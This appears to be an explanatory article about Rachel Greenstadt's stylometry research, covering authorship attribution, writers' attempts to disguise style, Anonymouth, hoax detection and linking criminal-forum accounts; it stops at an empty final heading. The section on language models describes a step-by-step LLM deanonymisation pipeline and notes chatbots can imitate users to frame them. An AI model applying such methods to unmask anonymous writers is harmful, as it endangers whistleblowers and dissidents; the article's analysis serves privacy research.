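# Rachel Greenstadt on stylometry, anonymity and privacy

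## Why does Greenstadt say writing style threatens anonymity?

Rachel Greenstadt is a computer scientist who studies privacy, especially how much a person's writing style reveals about their identity. Greenstadt ran the Privacy, Security and Automation Laboratory at Drexel University in Philadelphia and later moved to New York University, according to a biography from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Many of the laboratory's papers are about stylometry, the statistical analysis of style in text or code, which investigators often use to identify an author.

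Stylometry is older than the computer. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) describes its classic case, the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published anonymously in the late 18th century to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Researchers compared the 12 essays whose authorship was disputed with the candidates' known work, at first by word length and later by vocabulary, sentence structure and other habits. Most studies point to James Madison as the author.

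Greenstadt is concerned about people who have good reason to stay anonymous. She and her co-authors argue in several papers that software that hides where a message comes from doesn't change its wording, which may be enough on its own to identify the writer.

### How a program guesses an author

Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. It starts with writing samples whose authors are known. For the 2012 paper, 45 volunteers each provided about 6,500 words of their own formal writing, such as essays and work reports, which the researchers split into passages of about 500 words.

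The program then turns every passage into a row of numbers, called features. The largest set in the paper has 557 features. Of these, 403 are the frequencies of function words, the small grammatical words ("the", "of", "which") that text on any subject needs. Another 22 count parts of speech, and eight cover punctuation. The rest include measures of letters, digits, common letter combinations, word length and how many words occur only once or twice. These features are useful because writers seldom think about most of them, so the habits tend to persist when the topic changes.

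The researcher then trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Brennan and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundaries that best separate one author's passages from another's. Given an unsigned text, the researcher extracts the same 557 numbers, and the classifier scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. An investigator may care just as much about the runners-up, since narrowing 40 candidates to three is useful progress.

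The accuracy of a guess depends heavily on the number of candidate authors. In Drexel University's *Engineers release authorship software*, Michael Brennan, then a doctoral student at Drexel, said the laboratory's attribution software was 80 to 85% accurate with 40 candidates and about 6,500 words to compare against. Picking one of the 40 at random would be right 2.5% of the time. Even a crude method in the 2012 paper, which used a handful of measurements such as sentence length and syllables per word, was right 63% of the time with five authors and 25% with 40.

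All of these results come from closed-set tests, which assume that the true author is among the candidates. In an open set the author may be absent, so a sound method must sometimes return "none of these". This difference matters a great deal outside the laboratory, because a closed-set program will pick one of the candidates even if someone else wrote the text. The *Rachel Greenstadt* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2014 paper she wrote with three co-authors on breaking this "closed-world assumption". One way around the assumption is authorship verification, which tests whether two texts or accounts have the same author and can therefore rule out every candidate.

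### Alice, Bob and the hundred employees

The best-known anonymity tool is Tor, free software that passes a user's traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers. The website sees the IP address of the last computer in the chain, called the exit node, not the user's. Brennan and colleagues argue that Tor and similar tools focus on location and do not alter the content of the message.

They illustrate this with a story about Alice, a long-serving employee of the Widget Design Corporation who has seen harassment, unpaid overtime and pressure to copy competitors' designs. She publishes an anonymous open letter about it, taking great care to hide her IP address, and the press reports on it. Her employer, Bob, concludes from the details that the letter came from inside the company, which has about 100 staff. He collects 6,500 words of each employee's writing from reports and emails, runs a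 stylometry system, and comes to believe "with over 90% probability" that Alice is the author, which puts her job at risk.

The paper presents this as a realistic threat, achievable with the methods of 2012. It also cites Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who heard a talk on the subject at a hacker congress and later wrote that such a program would have shown that the same two people were behind all the organisation's press releases, summaries and correspondence. This is his conjecture about a hypothetical analysis, so it shows little more than that an insider took the danger seriously.

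The story makes Bob's task easier than it would probably be in practice. The confidence of over 90% is based on published results for a method called Writeprints, and most of the datasets in that research had 23,000 to 43,000 words per author, several times what Bob has. His samples are also of the wrong kind, since people write emails differently from open letters. Shlomo Argamon of the Illinois Institute of Technology raised this problem in 2018, when reporters were trying to identify the author of an anonymous New York Times opinion piece about the Trump administration. He explained in Talking Points Memo's *Word Sleuths Pore Over NYT Op-Ed For Clues* that a proper comparison needs samples of a similar type from every suspect. Alice also doesn't try to disguise her style. In the same 2012 paper, volunteers who tried to disguise theirs cut the accuracy of attribution to about the level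 of chance.

There is a further problem with the 90%, and some arithmetic brings it out. Suppose Bob has a verifier that correctly flags the true author 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These rates are illustrative and come from no experiment.) If exactly one person in a pool of *N* wrote the letter, and Bob has no other reason to suspect anybody, the chance that a flagged person is the author is roughly

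0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × (*N* − 1)).

| People in the pool | Correct flags, on average | False flags, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 99.99 | 0.9% |

So with 100 staff, Bob should expect the verifier to flag about two people, one of them innocent, which means each flag has about a 50% chance of being right. Across 10,000 people, the same verifier is close to useless by itself.

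These error rates limit Greenstadt's argument, since a stylometry program this inaccurate can't pick a stranger out of the whole internet. But 48% still puts Alice at risk, because Bob doesn't need the proof a court would and can simply watch two people instead of a hundred. If the letter describes a meeting that only ten people attended, the figure rises to 91%. Whistleblowers are often in that position, because what they know narrows the list of suspects before anyone analyzes the writing. An innocent person whom the program flags may suffer too.

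### Why Greenstadt thinks anonymity is worth protecting

Greenstadt's reasons start with how cheap storage and analysis of data change the balance of power in society, above all between large organisations and individuals. Greenstadt described this interest in *Q&A with Rachel Greenstadt '07 (Ph.D.)*, an undated Harvard SEAS interview from Greenstadt's time as an assistant professor at Drexel. Greenstadt said that taking part in social life increasingly requires people to release large amounts of information, and that researchers in the field should "push back against these trends" while keeping technology's benefits. These remarks are about data in general, but they fit the story of Alice and Bob quite well. Bob has an archive of staff writing that a company accumulates without trying, which gives him an advantage over Alice, who has nothing like it.

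Greenstadt was more specific in January 2012, when the laboratory had just released two programs, one for identifying authors and another, Anonymouth, for helping them disguise their style. In Drexel University's announcement, Greenstadt named human rights reporting, whistleblowing and "simply voicing unpopular opinions" as reasons to speak anonymously, and said that people who do so need to know how to be safe and "whether stylometry may reveal their identity". Greenstadt treated the danger as something to measure and hoped the programs would help answer that question.

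### Are people who seek anonymity mostly abusers?

Not everyone sympathizes with anonymous speakers. Champion, McDonald and colleagues (2019) write in *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* that people have cast Tor users both as ill-intentioned vandals and as vulnerable people worried about their privacy. If the first description were right, a technique that exposed them might do more good than harm. Greenstadt co-wrote that paper and two others that bear on the question. All three concern Wikipedia, which blocks most editing through Tor.

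*Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration* (Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt, 2017) draws on interviews Andrea Forte conducted in 2015 with 12 Tor users who had contributed to online projects and 11 Wikipedia editors with concerns about privacy. Of these 23 people, 12 worried about surveillance or loss of privacy, ten about losing a job or opportunity, nine about their own or their families' safety, nine about harassment, and six about damage to their reputation. Nine of the 12 Tor users spoke of surveillance, while eight of the 11 Wikipedia editors spoke of harassment, much of it from fellow editors.

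One interviewee moved human rights work to separate identities on Tor after attackers broke down a friend's door, beat him and threatened his family. Another, who is transgender and had a boss who ranted about transgender people, looked for protection before doing anything online. A Wikipedia editor with expertise in reproductive health avoided the abortion article because she edited under her real name. Some interviewees had also noticed the stylometric problem themselves, observing that patterns of behaviour or language can tie separate accounts to one person.

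Drexel University said the study's premise was that not everyone who avoids tracking is up to no good. The interviews support this, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do have bad intentions. The volunteers responded to invitations on mailing lists and social media, which a committed vandal has little reason to answer. The most frightened people are probably missing too. Nobody living in Iran or China volunteered, although editors passed the invitation on to specific people.

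Wikipedia blocks editing through Tor, but for years some edits got through. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) found 11,363 such edits to the English Wikipedia made between 2007 and 2018 by matching the IP address and time of edits against records of active Tor exit nodes. They then drew equally large samples, from the same months, of edits by people without an account using an ordinary IP address, people making their first edit from a new account, and established account holders.

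They measured quality in several ways. They calculated the share of edits that another editor later reverted, restoring the page to its earlier state, and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each edit added and that survived the next seven revisions. They also had four people judge whether each edit in a subsample was damaging, without showing them who had made it.

| Group | Article edits that others reverted | Edits that coders judged non-damaging | Surviving tokens per edit (mean, 2007–2013) |
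|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 41.1% | 70.1% | 547 |
| No account, ordinary IP address | 30.3% | 72.1% | 282 |
| First edit from an account | 35.2% | 64.6% | 456 |
| Established account | 5.5% | 92.7% | 836 |

In the blind coding, seven in ten Tor edits did no damage, about the same share as for other newcomers and well below that for established editors. The gap between Tor and first-time edits is described as statistically insignificant in the paper's text, while first-time edits are significantly worse in its regression output, but in both cases Tor edits are no worse. Tor edits were reverted more often partly because editors were suspicious of Tor itself. When editors gave a reason for undoing a Tor edit, 7.6% of the reasons referred to matters such as proxies, bans or multiple accounts.

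Tor users did break one rule more often, Wikipedia's ban on reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear breaches among the Tor edits, and 102 possible ones when they allowed for users switching between exit nodes. When they searched around the reverts in all three comparison groups, they found 13. The difference is not surprising, because changing IP address is an easy way to evade the rule.

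The study includes only edits by people who got past a block. They may have been unusually persistent, for good or bad reasons, or just lucky, and reanalyzing the data can't correct for that. The study also counts edits rather than people, so a vandal who made many edits counts more than someone who fixed a single date, and it leaves out Tor users who were logged in to an account. Within those limits, it is decent evidence against the view that people who seek anonymity are mostly there to cause trouble. Tor users also edited articles on politics, technology and religion more than the other groups did, which is roughly what one would expect if some of them had something to fear.

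### What language models add

Bob needed a list of suspects and a lot of writing by each. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have loosened both requirements. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested these models on deanonymisation, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a person.

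In one experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. One model condensed each user's posts into a profile and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. A second model, with access to web search, then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its guesses were right. In most of the remaining cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

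A separate experiment replaced open web search with a fixed procedure in four steps, so that the researchers could see which step did the work:

- **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and lists whatever might identify them: job, city, interests, stray personal details, sometimes writing style.
- **Search.** Software converts the lists into strings of numbers that represent their meaning and retrieves the closest matches from a large pool.
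- **Reason.** A model compares the top candidates with the target and picks one, or none.
- **Calibrate.** The model attaches a confidence to its choice, and the attacker discards weak matches.

The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of guesses were right, the procedure found 45.1% of the matches. Search without the reasoning step found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%.

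The last step matters for the base-rate problem because an attacker who can stay silent in doubtful cases can push false flags far below the 1% of the illustration above. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later half and estimated from them that an attack could still find about 9% of identifiable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That figure is somewhat doubtful because it requires a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, and the test included only 5,000 targets without a match, far too few to measure a rate so small. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their main results also somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, since people who once linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page had made little effort to hide their identity.

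These experiments widen the threat to anonymity, but they don't directly test Greenstadt's claim about style. The paper describes its primary signal as what people say, rather than how they say it. A LinkedIn page is mostly a list of jobs and schools, with hardly any prose to compare, so function words can have played little part in the matching. Even if someone in Alice's position rewrote every sentence, the facts in her letter would still expose her, and a model can now assemble such facts for a few dollars.

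A newer test comes closer to the stylometric claim. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It gave the right username 69% of the time for comments by very active Reddit users. A review shows what its author knows and cares about as well as how they write, so this test doesn't separate style from content either. Success also depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. For now, that protects an employee who has written only internal reports, but anyone with a chatbot account could identify a blogger or academic with years of public prose, without first collecting samples of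 their writing.

Greenstadt does not appear to have commented publicly on these attacks in 2025 or 2026. NYU Tandon's reports on the laboratory's recent work cover deceptive advertisements, ad blockers and propaganda.

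## Can writers hide their style, and do the tools work?

Someone in Alice's position could try to disguise her writing style. Researchers call this obfuscation if the writer only wants to avoid recognition, and imitation if the writer tries to make the text look like a particular person's work. Greenstadt's laboratory tested whether ordinary people can do either, and then built software to help them. The study of writing that people alter to mislead the analysis is called adversarial stylometry.

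### The disguise experiments

The first version of the experiment dates from 2009. For *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt asked students, colleagues and acquaintances for about 5,000 words of earlier formal writing and two new passages, one disguising their own style and one imitating a novelist. The participants knew nothing about stylometry and spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task. The paper lists 15 participants, but the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, which the laboratory released for other researchers, has 12.

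For the 2012 paper, Brennan and colleagues repeated the exercise with strangers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They offered three dollars, plus two more for following the quality guidelines. The 45 submissions out of 100 that met the requirements make up the Extended-Brennan-Greenstadt corpus. After submitting their earlier writing, the participants described their neighbourhood in about 500 words, as if for a college application, while trying to hide their identity. They were not told how to hide it. They then read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style.

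Three programs then tried to name the authors. Two were the support vector machine and the crude method based on sentence length and similar measurements. The third looked at vocabulary. For each word that an unsigned text shares with a candidate's known writing, it multiplies the number of shared uses, *n*, by the number of synonyms the word has, *s*, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (*n* × *s*)

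A word with many synonyms counts for more because the choice is more informative when the writer had more alternatives, such as "green" for "verdant". The program skips the 319 most common English words and picks the candidate with the highest score.

The researchers drew 1,000 random groups of each size, from five to 40 candidates, trained the programs on the earlier writing and tested them on the new passages. Accuracy on the disguised passages fell to around chance. The abstract says all the techniques fell to the level of random guessing, but the results section reports that the support vector machine stayed above chance.

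Imitation worked too. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the programs attributed the imitations to McCarthy up to 67% of the time, although the support vector machine made this mistake only about half as often as the other two. The 2009 paper had reported rates of 68 to 91% in tests with at most five candidates.

Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and their texts did have shorter sentences and simpler words. These changes directly affect the few measurements that the crude method relies on.

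Later work suggests that the participants left more traces than these programs detected. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a survey of the field, describes a 2010 study in which Patrick Juola and Darren Vescovi tried 160 combinations of features and methods on the first corpus. Most identified disguised authors clearly more often than chance, and three-letter sequences were the most informative feature. On the larger corpus, a support vector machine with better-scaled features identified the author of a disguised passage about 35% of the time with five candidates (chance is 20%) and 15% with 40 (chance is 2.5%). The participants had evaded three particular programs, but a writer can't know which program an employer will use.

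### Why the missing control group matters

The comparison also had a flaw. Brennan and colleagues measured accuracy on the disguised passages against accuracy on the participants' old writing, but in the disguised passages the participants were both trying to hide and writing about a new subject for a new kind of reader. Either difference could make an author harder to recognize.

The old writing was an especially easy test because each person's 500-word passages came from only about five documents. A program could train on most of an essay, then be tested on another passage from the same essay and succeed partly by recognizing the topic. Measuring the effect of disguise requires a control group of people who write the same new essay without trying to hide their style.

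Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, supplied one. They recruited new participants on Mechanical Turk in 2019, asked all of them to describe their neighbourhood, and randomly assigned them to write normally (21 people), hide their style (27) or imitate McCarthy (17). They also put the control group's essays through machine translation. The table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine.

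| What happened to the essay | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written normally (control) | 48.9% | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Written to hide the author's style | 29.4% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Written in imitation of McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | too few writers |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 34.8% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Translated into German and back | 38.9% | 26.5% | 22.6% |
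| Translated via German and Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 23.6% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |

With ten candidates, the program identified only 37% of the people who weren't hiding their style. On the old writing from 2012, the same kind of program was right 82% of the time with 40 candidates. Much of the drop in accuracy that Brennan and colleagues attributed to disguise would therefore probably have happened without it. Disguise still helped, since trying to hide cut accuracy from 37% to 14%, and imitation cut it to 22%.

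Alice's case is closer to the control condition than to the easy test with old writing, since Bob's samples are of a different kind from her letter. A program that is right 37% of the time among ten people is much less alarming than the laboratory's 80 to 85% among 40. Because it had no control group, the 2012 paper overstated how well disguise protects writers, and the figures for undisguised writing probably overstate the danger too.

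The replication's own weakness is its small size. Wang and colleagues report very small p-values, but they compared 1,000 overlapping groups drawn from the same few dozen people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The result with 20 candidates means that the program could identify roughly six of the 21 control writers and one of the 27 who tried to hide, which is a sizeable difference. The difference between hiding and imitating is much less certain, and it is the reverse of the 2012 result, in which imitation reduced the support vector machine's accuracy more than hiding did. Wang and colleagues suggest that McCarthy's style may suit a narrative of one's day better than a description of one's neighbourhood.

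Disguise can also harm other people. When a closed-set program is right 14% of the time, it names an innocent person the other 86% of the time. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the wrong guesses often fell on certain participants, whose normal style resembled other people's disguises. In a company, such a person could be suspected of writing a letter they had never seen.

### Round-trip translation

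Round-trip translation is an attempt to change a text's style by machine-translating it into another language and back. It appeals to people because it takes no skill. Brennan and colleagues tested it on the 12-author corpus with the free services then available. With Google's service, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 65% to 50% after translation through German and to 46% after Japanese. The vocabulary method's accuracy changed little, from 84.5% before translation to 80.5% after German and 84.8% after Japanese. The researchers concluded that translation did not offer enough protection.

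Translation also damaged the text. McCarthy's "the things you put into your head are there forever" came back from German as "the things that you are dead set on always there". Simple sentences survived better, but often changed too little to hide the writer's style.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about translation. In their replication, translating text into Japanese and back cut accuracy among ten candidates from 37% to 24%, nearly as much as imitation did. But that is a reduction of about a third, compared with just under 30% in 2012, so translation does not seem to have become a far better disguise. It looks more promising mainly because disguise by hand looked less impressive when compared with a control group. The evidence is also thin, since with 20 candidates the change amounts to about two essays out of 21.

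The quality of translation has clearly improved. Google moved from statistical methods to neural networks in 2016, and Wang and colleagues found few drastic changes of meaning. But spelling mistakes can survive translation. One participant's "optomistic" went into German and back unchanged, which could expose anyone who habitually misspells the word. Online translation services are also risky because they receive the original text. Wang and colleagues advise people at high risk to use only software that works offline.

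An example in Wang's survey shows what this level of protection might mean for one person. Machine Zone, a games company, sued an anonymous reviewer over a critical post on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and an appeal court let Glassdoor defend the reviewer's anonymity. Wang imagined that the company had used stylometry instead, with 17 participants from the replication standing in for its staff. A program that counted function words ranked the true author first. After the review was translated into German and back, the author dropped to third. That might prevent a direct accusation, but the author would still be among the top few suspects.

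### Anonymouth

If people can disguise their style unaided, software that shows them what to change should help them do it better. The laboratory presented such a program, Anonymouth, along with JStylo, its program for identifying authors, in December 2011 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. Greenstadt told Drexel University that the programs should also give people outside the laboratory a way "to learn about these issues".

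*Anonymouth Revamped (2013)*, a summary by the developers, sets out how it works:

1. The writer loads the draft, some of their own earlier writing, and documents by at least three other people.
2. JStylo extracts the features of all these texts, trains a classifier on the known writing and shows the writer whom the draft most resembles.
3. Anonymouth sorts the values of each feature into clusters. From these and the writer's own averages, it proposes several sets of target values. Someone who uses "which" far more often than the others might get a lower target for that word.
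4. It tests each set of targets on the classifier and keeps the one that makes the draft look most anonymous.
5. It suggests things to add, remove or rephrase. The writer edits the draft and runs the analysis again, as often as they like.

Andrew McDonald, a doctoral student at Drexel, and four co-authors, including Afroz and Greenstadt, reported a user study of the original version in the 2012 paper *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*. In the study, 80% of the participants managed to anonymize their documents, but only as measured against a fixed set of other authors and a limited set of features. The protection failed against fuller sets of features. This is a serious limitation because the investigator chooses the features and the writer never sees them.

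The paper's title also hints at a usability problem. Anonymouth at first showed people the raw features, such as letter combinations, and told them to use each one more or less often. The developers admitted that this made the program "completely unusable". It is hard to write a sentence with fewer *i*'s and still concentrate on what it means.

The 2013 redesign was meant to fix this, but sensible advice remained hard to produce. In 2016 another group of Drexel students released a friendlier version called Worden. A university press officer who tried it reported in Drexel University's *Struggles With Anonymity and Reaganspeak* that some suggestions were reasonable, such as using fewer proper nouns, but that Worden also suggested using more 13-letter words and more of the letter combination "ati".

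Even when the edits are possible, they may make the prose worse. Laura Bennett of The New Republic asked Greenstadt's team to anonymize some famous passages. The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* became "It was both a great time, and a poor time". In *Middlemarch*, George Eliot attributes a character's plain clothes partly to her family's pride, but the anonymized version changed "pride" to "price". A dissident could accept clumsy prose, but an error that changes the meaning of a description of fraud or abuse could defeat the purpose of publishing it.

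Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014), in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, also criticized Anonymouth for requiring two extra collections of documents. Instead, they paid strangers to rewrite reviews of businesses on Yelp. According to Wang's survey, this cut the accuracy of attribution among 40 candidates from 95% to 55%, and other workers judged that the rewrites kept the meaning. For a whistleblower, though, showing the draft to a stranger creates a new risk.

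In Technical.ly's *Why Drexel’s Rachel Greenstadt is a big deal*, Greenstadt described her university laboratory's releases in general as "research code, not production code." The laboratory had no dedicated engineers or interface designers, and graduate students did most of the work.

Anonymouth is no longer a practical option. According to the Privacy, Security and Automation Lab's *Anonymouth* page, version 0.5 needs Java 7, runs only from inside a programming environment and has a fatal memory bug on Macs. The lab also warns that the program can't guarantee anonymity. The code was last updated in July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Wang and colleagues call the program "virtually unusable" on current operating systems, and they found no maintained alternative for people without technical skills.

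### Rewriting by language models

Chatbots have made much of what Anonymouth did unnecessary. A writer can paste in a draft, ask for a plain style and get fluent text within seconds, without supplying sample documents or following advice about the letter *i*. It is less clear whether the result hides the author. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification (2026)* distinguishes obfuscation from ordinary paraphrasing, which may leave the author's style in place. It also cites a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing and imitation by language models can make authorship verification less reliable.

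Confusing one program is encouraging, but a good defence also has to keep the text's meaning. That conflicts with hiding the writer's style, because the safest rewrite shares nothing with the original. In 2024, for example, Bao and Carpuat trained a model to balance privacy against accuracy of meaning and fluency. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

A defence also has to work against an attacker who knows about it. Gröndahl (2019) points out that an investigator can run every suspect's known writing through the same rewriting tool and train a classifier on the results. The classifier then learns whichever habits remain after the rewriting. Wang's survey reports several studies in which such training greatly weakened existing defences. It also cites 2015 work that reversed rule-based changes, including the kind Anonymouth suggests.

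Gröndahl found that adding randomness to the rewriting helps the writer. This may favour language models, because their output varies between attempts and an investigator would have to guess which model and instructions the writer used. This advantage is only plausible, though. Wang and colleagues say that paraphrasing by language models deserves study as a defence, but their controlled experiment did not include it.

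How much protection a writer needs also depends on who they are. Iyyer asked models to rate their familiarity with different writers from 0 to 3. Two of them, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon, named the author of 58 to 61% of texts by writers they rated 3, but only 1 to 4% of texts by writers they rated 0. Iyyer also found that models can imitate the users they recognize. In 2012 people needed a 2,500-word sample and some effort to write like McCarthy, but now anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a particular blogger, so it is easier to frame someone.

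Using a chatbot has the same problem as online translation, because the company that runs the service receives the original draft. A model that runs on the writer's own computer avoids this unless the employer monitors the computer. Writers who disguise their style by hand don't have to trust a computer, which is one reason Wang and colleagues think manual disguise still deserves attention.

Changing style also doesn't hide the facts in a text, which were the main clues in the attacks that Lermen and colleagues tested. To remove those clues, Alice would have to leave out dates, meetings and job details, which often persuade a journalist to believe an anonymous letter.

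## How can the same analysis expose fraud, and how far can it be trusted?

A con artist can change their writing style as easily as a whistleblower can. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012) called the results of the disguise experiments good for privacy but worrying for anyone trying to stop fraud. They therefore built a program to detect when an author has disguised their style, even if nobody can identify the author.

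### Detecting a disguise

Greenstadt and her colleagues trained a support vector machine with 707 features to sort passages into ordinary writing, obfuscation and imitations of Cormac McCarthy. The passages came from 68 people, the 12 from the first disguise experiment and 56 from Mechanical Turk. The classifier learned the traits that disguised writing shares across people, rather than each person's habits.

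The researchers reported an F-measure of 96.6%, a score that combines precision (the share of a program's flags that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases that it finds). This score makes the program look better than it is, because the results for the separate categories imply that nearly nine in ten passages were ordinary. A program that never flagged anything would have been right almost 90% of the time. The category results are more informative. The program correctly labelled 86% of the obfuscated passages, 83% of the imitations and 98.5% of the ordinary writing.

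The lack of a control group is a problem here too, since the disguised passages were a different kind of writing from the ordinary ones. Some of the best clues to imitation were "she", "he" and "herself", probably because the volunteers had to narrate their day in the third person. Clues to obfuscation included "alot", "cuz" and "theres", which are rare in work reports whether or not the author is hiding. Afroz and colleagues replied that the program did equally well without topic words and that function words don't depend on content. But function words differ between a report and a story, so the program may partly have learned to detect the kind of writing rather than the disguise.

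The program did worse on unfamiliar writing. The researchers trained it on the volunteers' texts and tested it on 33 winning entries from contests to imitate Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. It recognized only 57% of them as imitations. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed research on deceptive text more broadly and found the same weakness. Clues that worked in one collection failed on other subjects. Gröndahl and Asokan suggested that deception leaves no stylistic trace independent of content.

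### "A Gay Girl in Damascus"

The researchers also tried the detector on a famous hoax. Thomas MacMaster, a 40-year-old American, wrote the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus" as Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian. News organisations, including CNN and The Guardian, interviewed "Amina" by email. When a supposed cousin announced that the Syrian police had abducted her, thousands of people rallied to her support and the US State Department investigated, drawing attention that exposed the hoax.

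The detector missed the deception, flagging only 14% of the blog posts, which the researchers attributed to chance. MacMaster had been posting as Amina in an online discussion group since 2006, which gave him years to develop her voice, while the volunteers whose writing trained the program had spent about an hour at most on theirs.

Ordinary authorship attribution did better. The candidates were MacMaster, his wife Britta Froelicher, and "Amina" as she wrote in the discussion group. The program attributed 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster, ten posts to Froelicher and the rest to Amina. Afroz and colleagues concluded that a false style is hard to keep up for long.

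Stylometry helped to choose between a husband and wife after other evidence had led to their home, but this test doesn't show that it could have found them. MacMaster and Froelicher were already suspects because Amina's account used his address and the blog used photographs from Froelicher's online album. Since Amina was MacMaster, Froelicher was the only wrong answer available. When the researchers tested Amina's posts in the discussion group, the program attributed none of them to MacMaster.

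### When a disguise looks like guilt

A real gay woman blogging from Damascus would have had good reason to disguise her writing. If she had disguised it the way the volunteers did, the detector would probably have flagged her and not MacMaster.

Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, saw this danger early. In *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (2012), he analyzed the 12-person corpus with a simpler method based on three-letter sequences. The method flagged five of the six disguised texts but also six of the 28 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged texts were honest. If only one text in 100 were disguised, the same error rates would make about 96% of flags false.

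Juola compared disguised writing to encrypted email, which can attract suspicion simply because it is rare. Disguise may look just as suspicious to someone who thinks innocent people have nothing to hide. A program like Anonymouth could also leave recognizable marks in a text, and an investigator could look for people who have it installed. In a later poster, *Is “Fake” a Writing Style?* (2019), Juola warned that people could take a detectable "fake" style as evidence of harmful intent.

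Afroz and colleagues were more cheerful, writing that the state of the art seemed to offer "a perfect balance between privacy and security", since disguised authors are hard to identify but their disguise is often detectable. That is too optimistic, although the harm from detection depends on the writer's situation. Being flagged as disguised would hardly hurt Alice, because anyone who sends an anonymous letter is obviously hiding. It might even protect her colleagues by giving Bob a reason to distrust any name his program produces. The danger is greater for a dissident who writes under an invented name and needs to pass for an ordinary blogger.

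Juola suggested that an expert witness could tell a court that an imitation would have left traces and that the document has none. The detector can't support that testimony because it misses 43% of skilled imitations.

### Linking accounts in criminal forums

Greenstadt's laboratory also studied underground forums where members traded stolen credit cards, hacked accounts and spamming techniques. *Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) used the leaked databases of four such forums, including members' private messages. The forums prohibited second accounts, which members could use to cheat one another, but many people had them anyway.

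The messages were in Russian, German and English, full of slang, and mixed with lists of card numbers. The researchers removed the lists by searching for repeated patterns without verbs, and added features suited to the forums' languages and slang. Together these changes improved accuracy by 10 to 15%. When they had at least 4,500 words from each member, their program attributed private messages correctly 77 to 84% of the time.

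Finding second accounts is harder, because nobody has a list of which accounts belong together. For two accounts, A and B, the method works like this:

1. Train a classifier on every account except A.
2. Run A's messages through it. The classifier has to divide its probability among the remaining accounts, and the average share that goes to B is P(A→B).
3. Do the same with B left out, which gives P(B→A).
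4. Multiply the two: score = P(A→B) × P(B→A).

If one person runs both accounts, each should be a good match for the other. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a low score when the match is good in only one direction. In a test with 179 accounts, guessing would give each of the other 178 a probability of 1/178, so a pair would score about 0.00003. The researchers linked two accounts if they scored above 0.004, more than 100 times as high.

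That test used members who had registered on two German forums with the same email address, which gave 28 known pairs. The method found 23 of them and wrongly linked four other pairs, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 82%. It did slightly better on 100 blogs by 50 people, finding 92% of the pairs at 90% precision.

The researchers then searched one forum, Carders, for unknown pairs of accounts belonging to the same person. It had 221 members with enough private messages, which made 24,310 possible pairs, and the researchers checked the 21 highest-scoring pairs by hand. They judged ten matches to be correct, three probably correct, and six wrong or probably wrong. The other two were unclear. Some of the evidence was very good. Several pairs shared a number on the messaging service ICQ, and one member had asked the administrators to give back his other account. One false match came from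 two friends who apparently shared their accounts. This check is less rigorous than the email test, because the researchers knew that the pairs they were judging had scored highly.

The method also needs a lot of text, preferably from similar sites. In *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found that attribution accuracy fell from 83.5% to 34.3% when the known and unknown texts came from different kinds of site.

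### Does showing people the risk justify the research?

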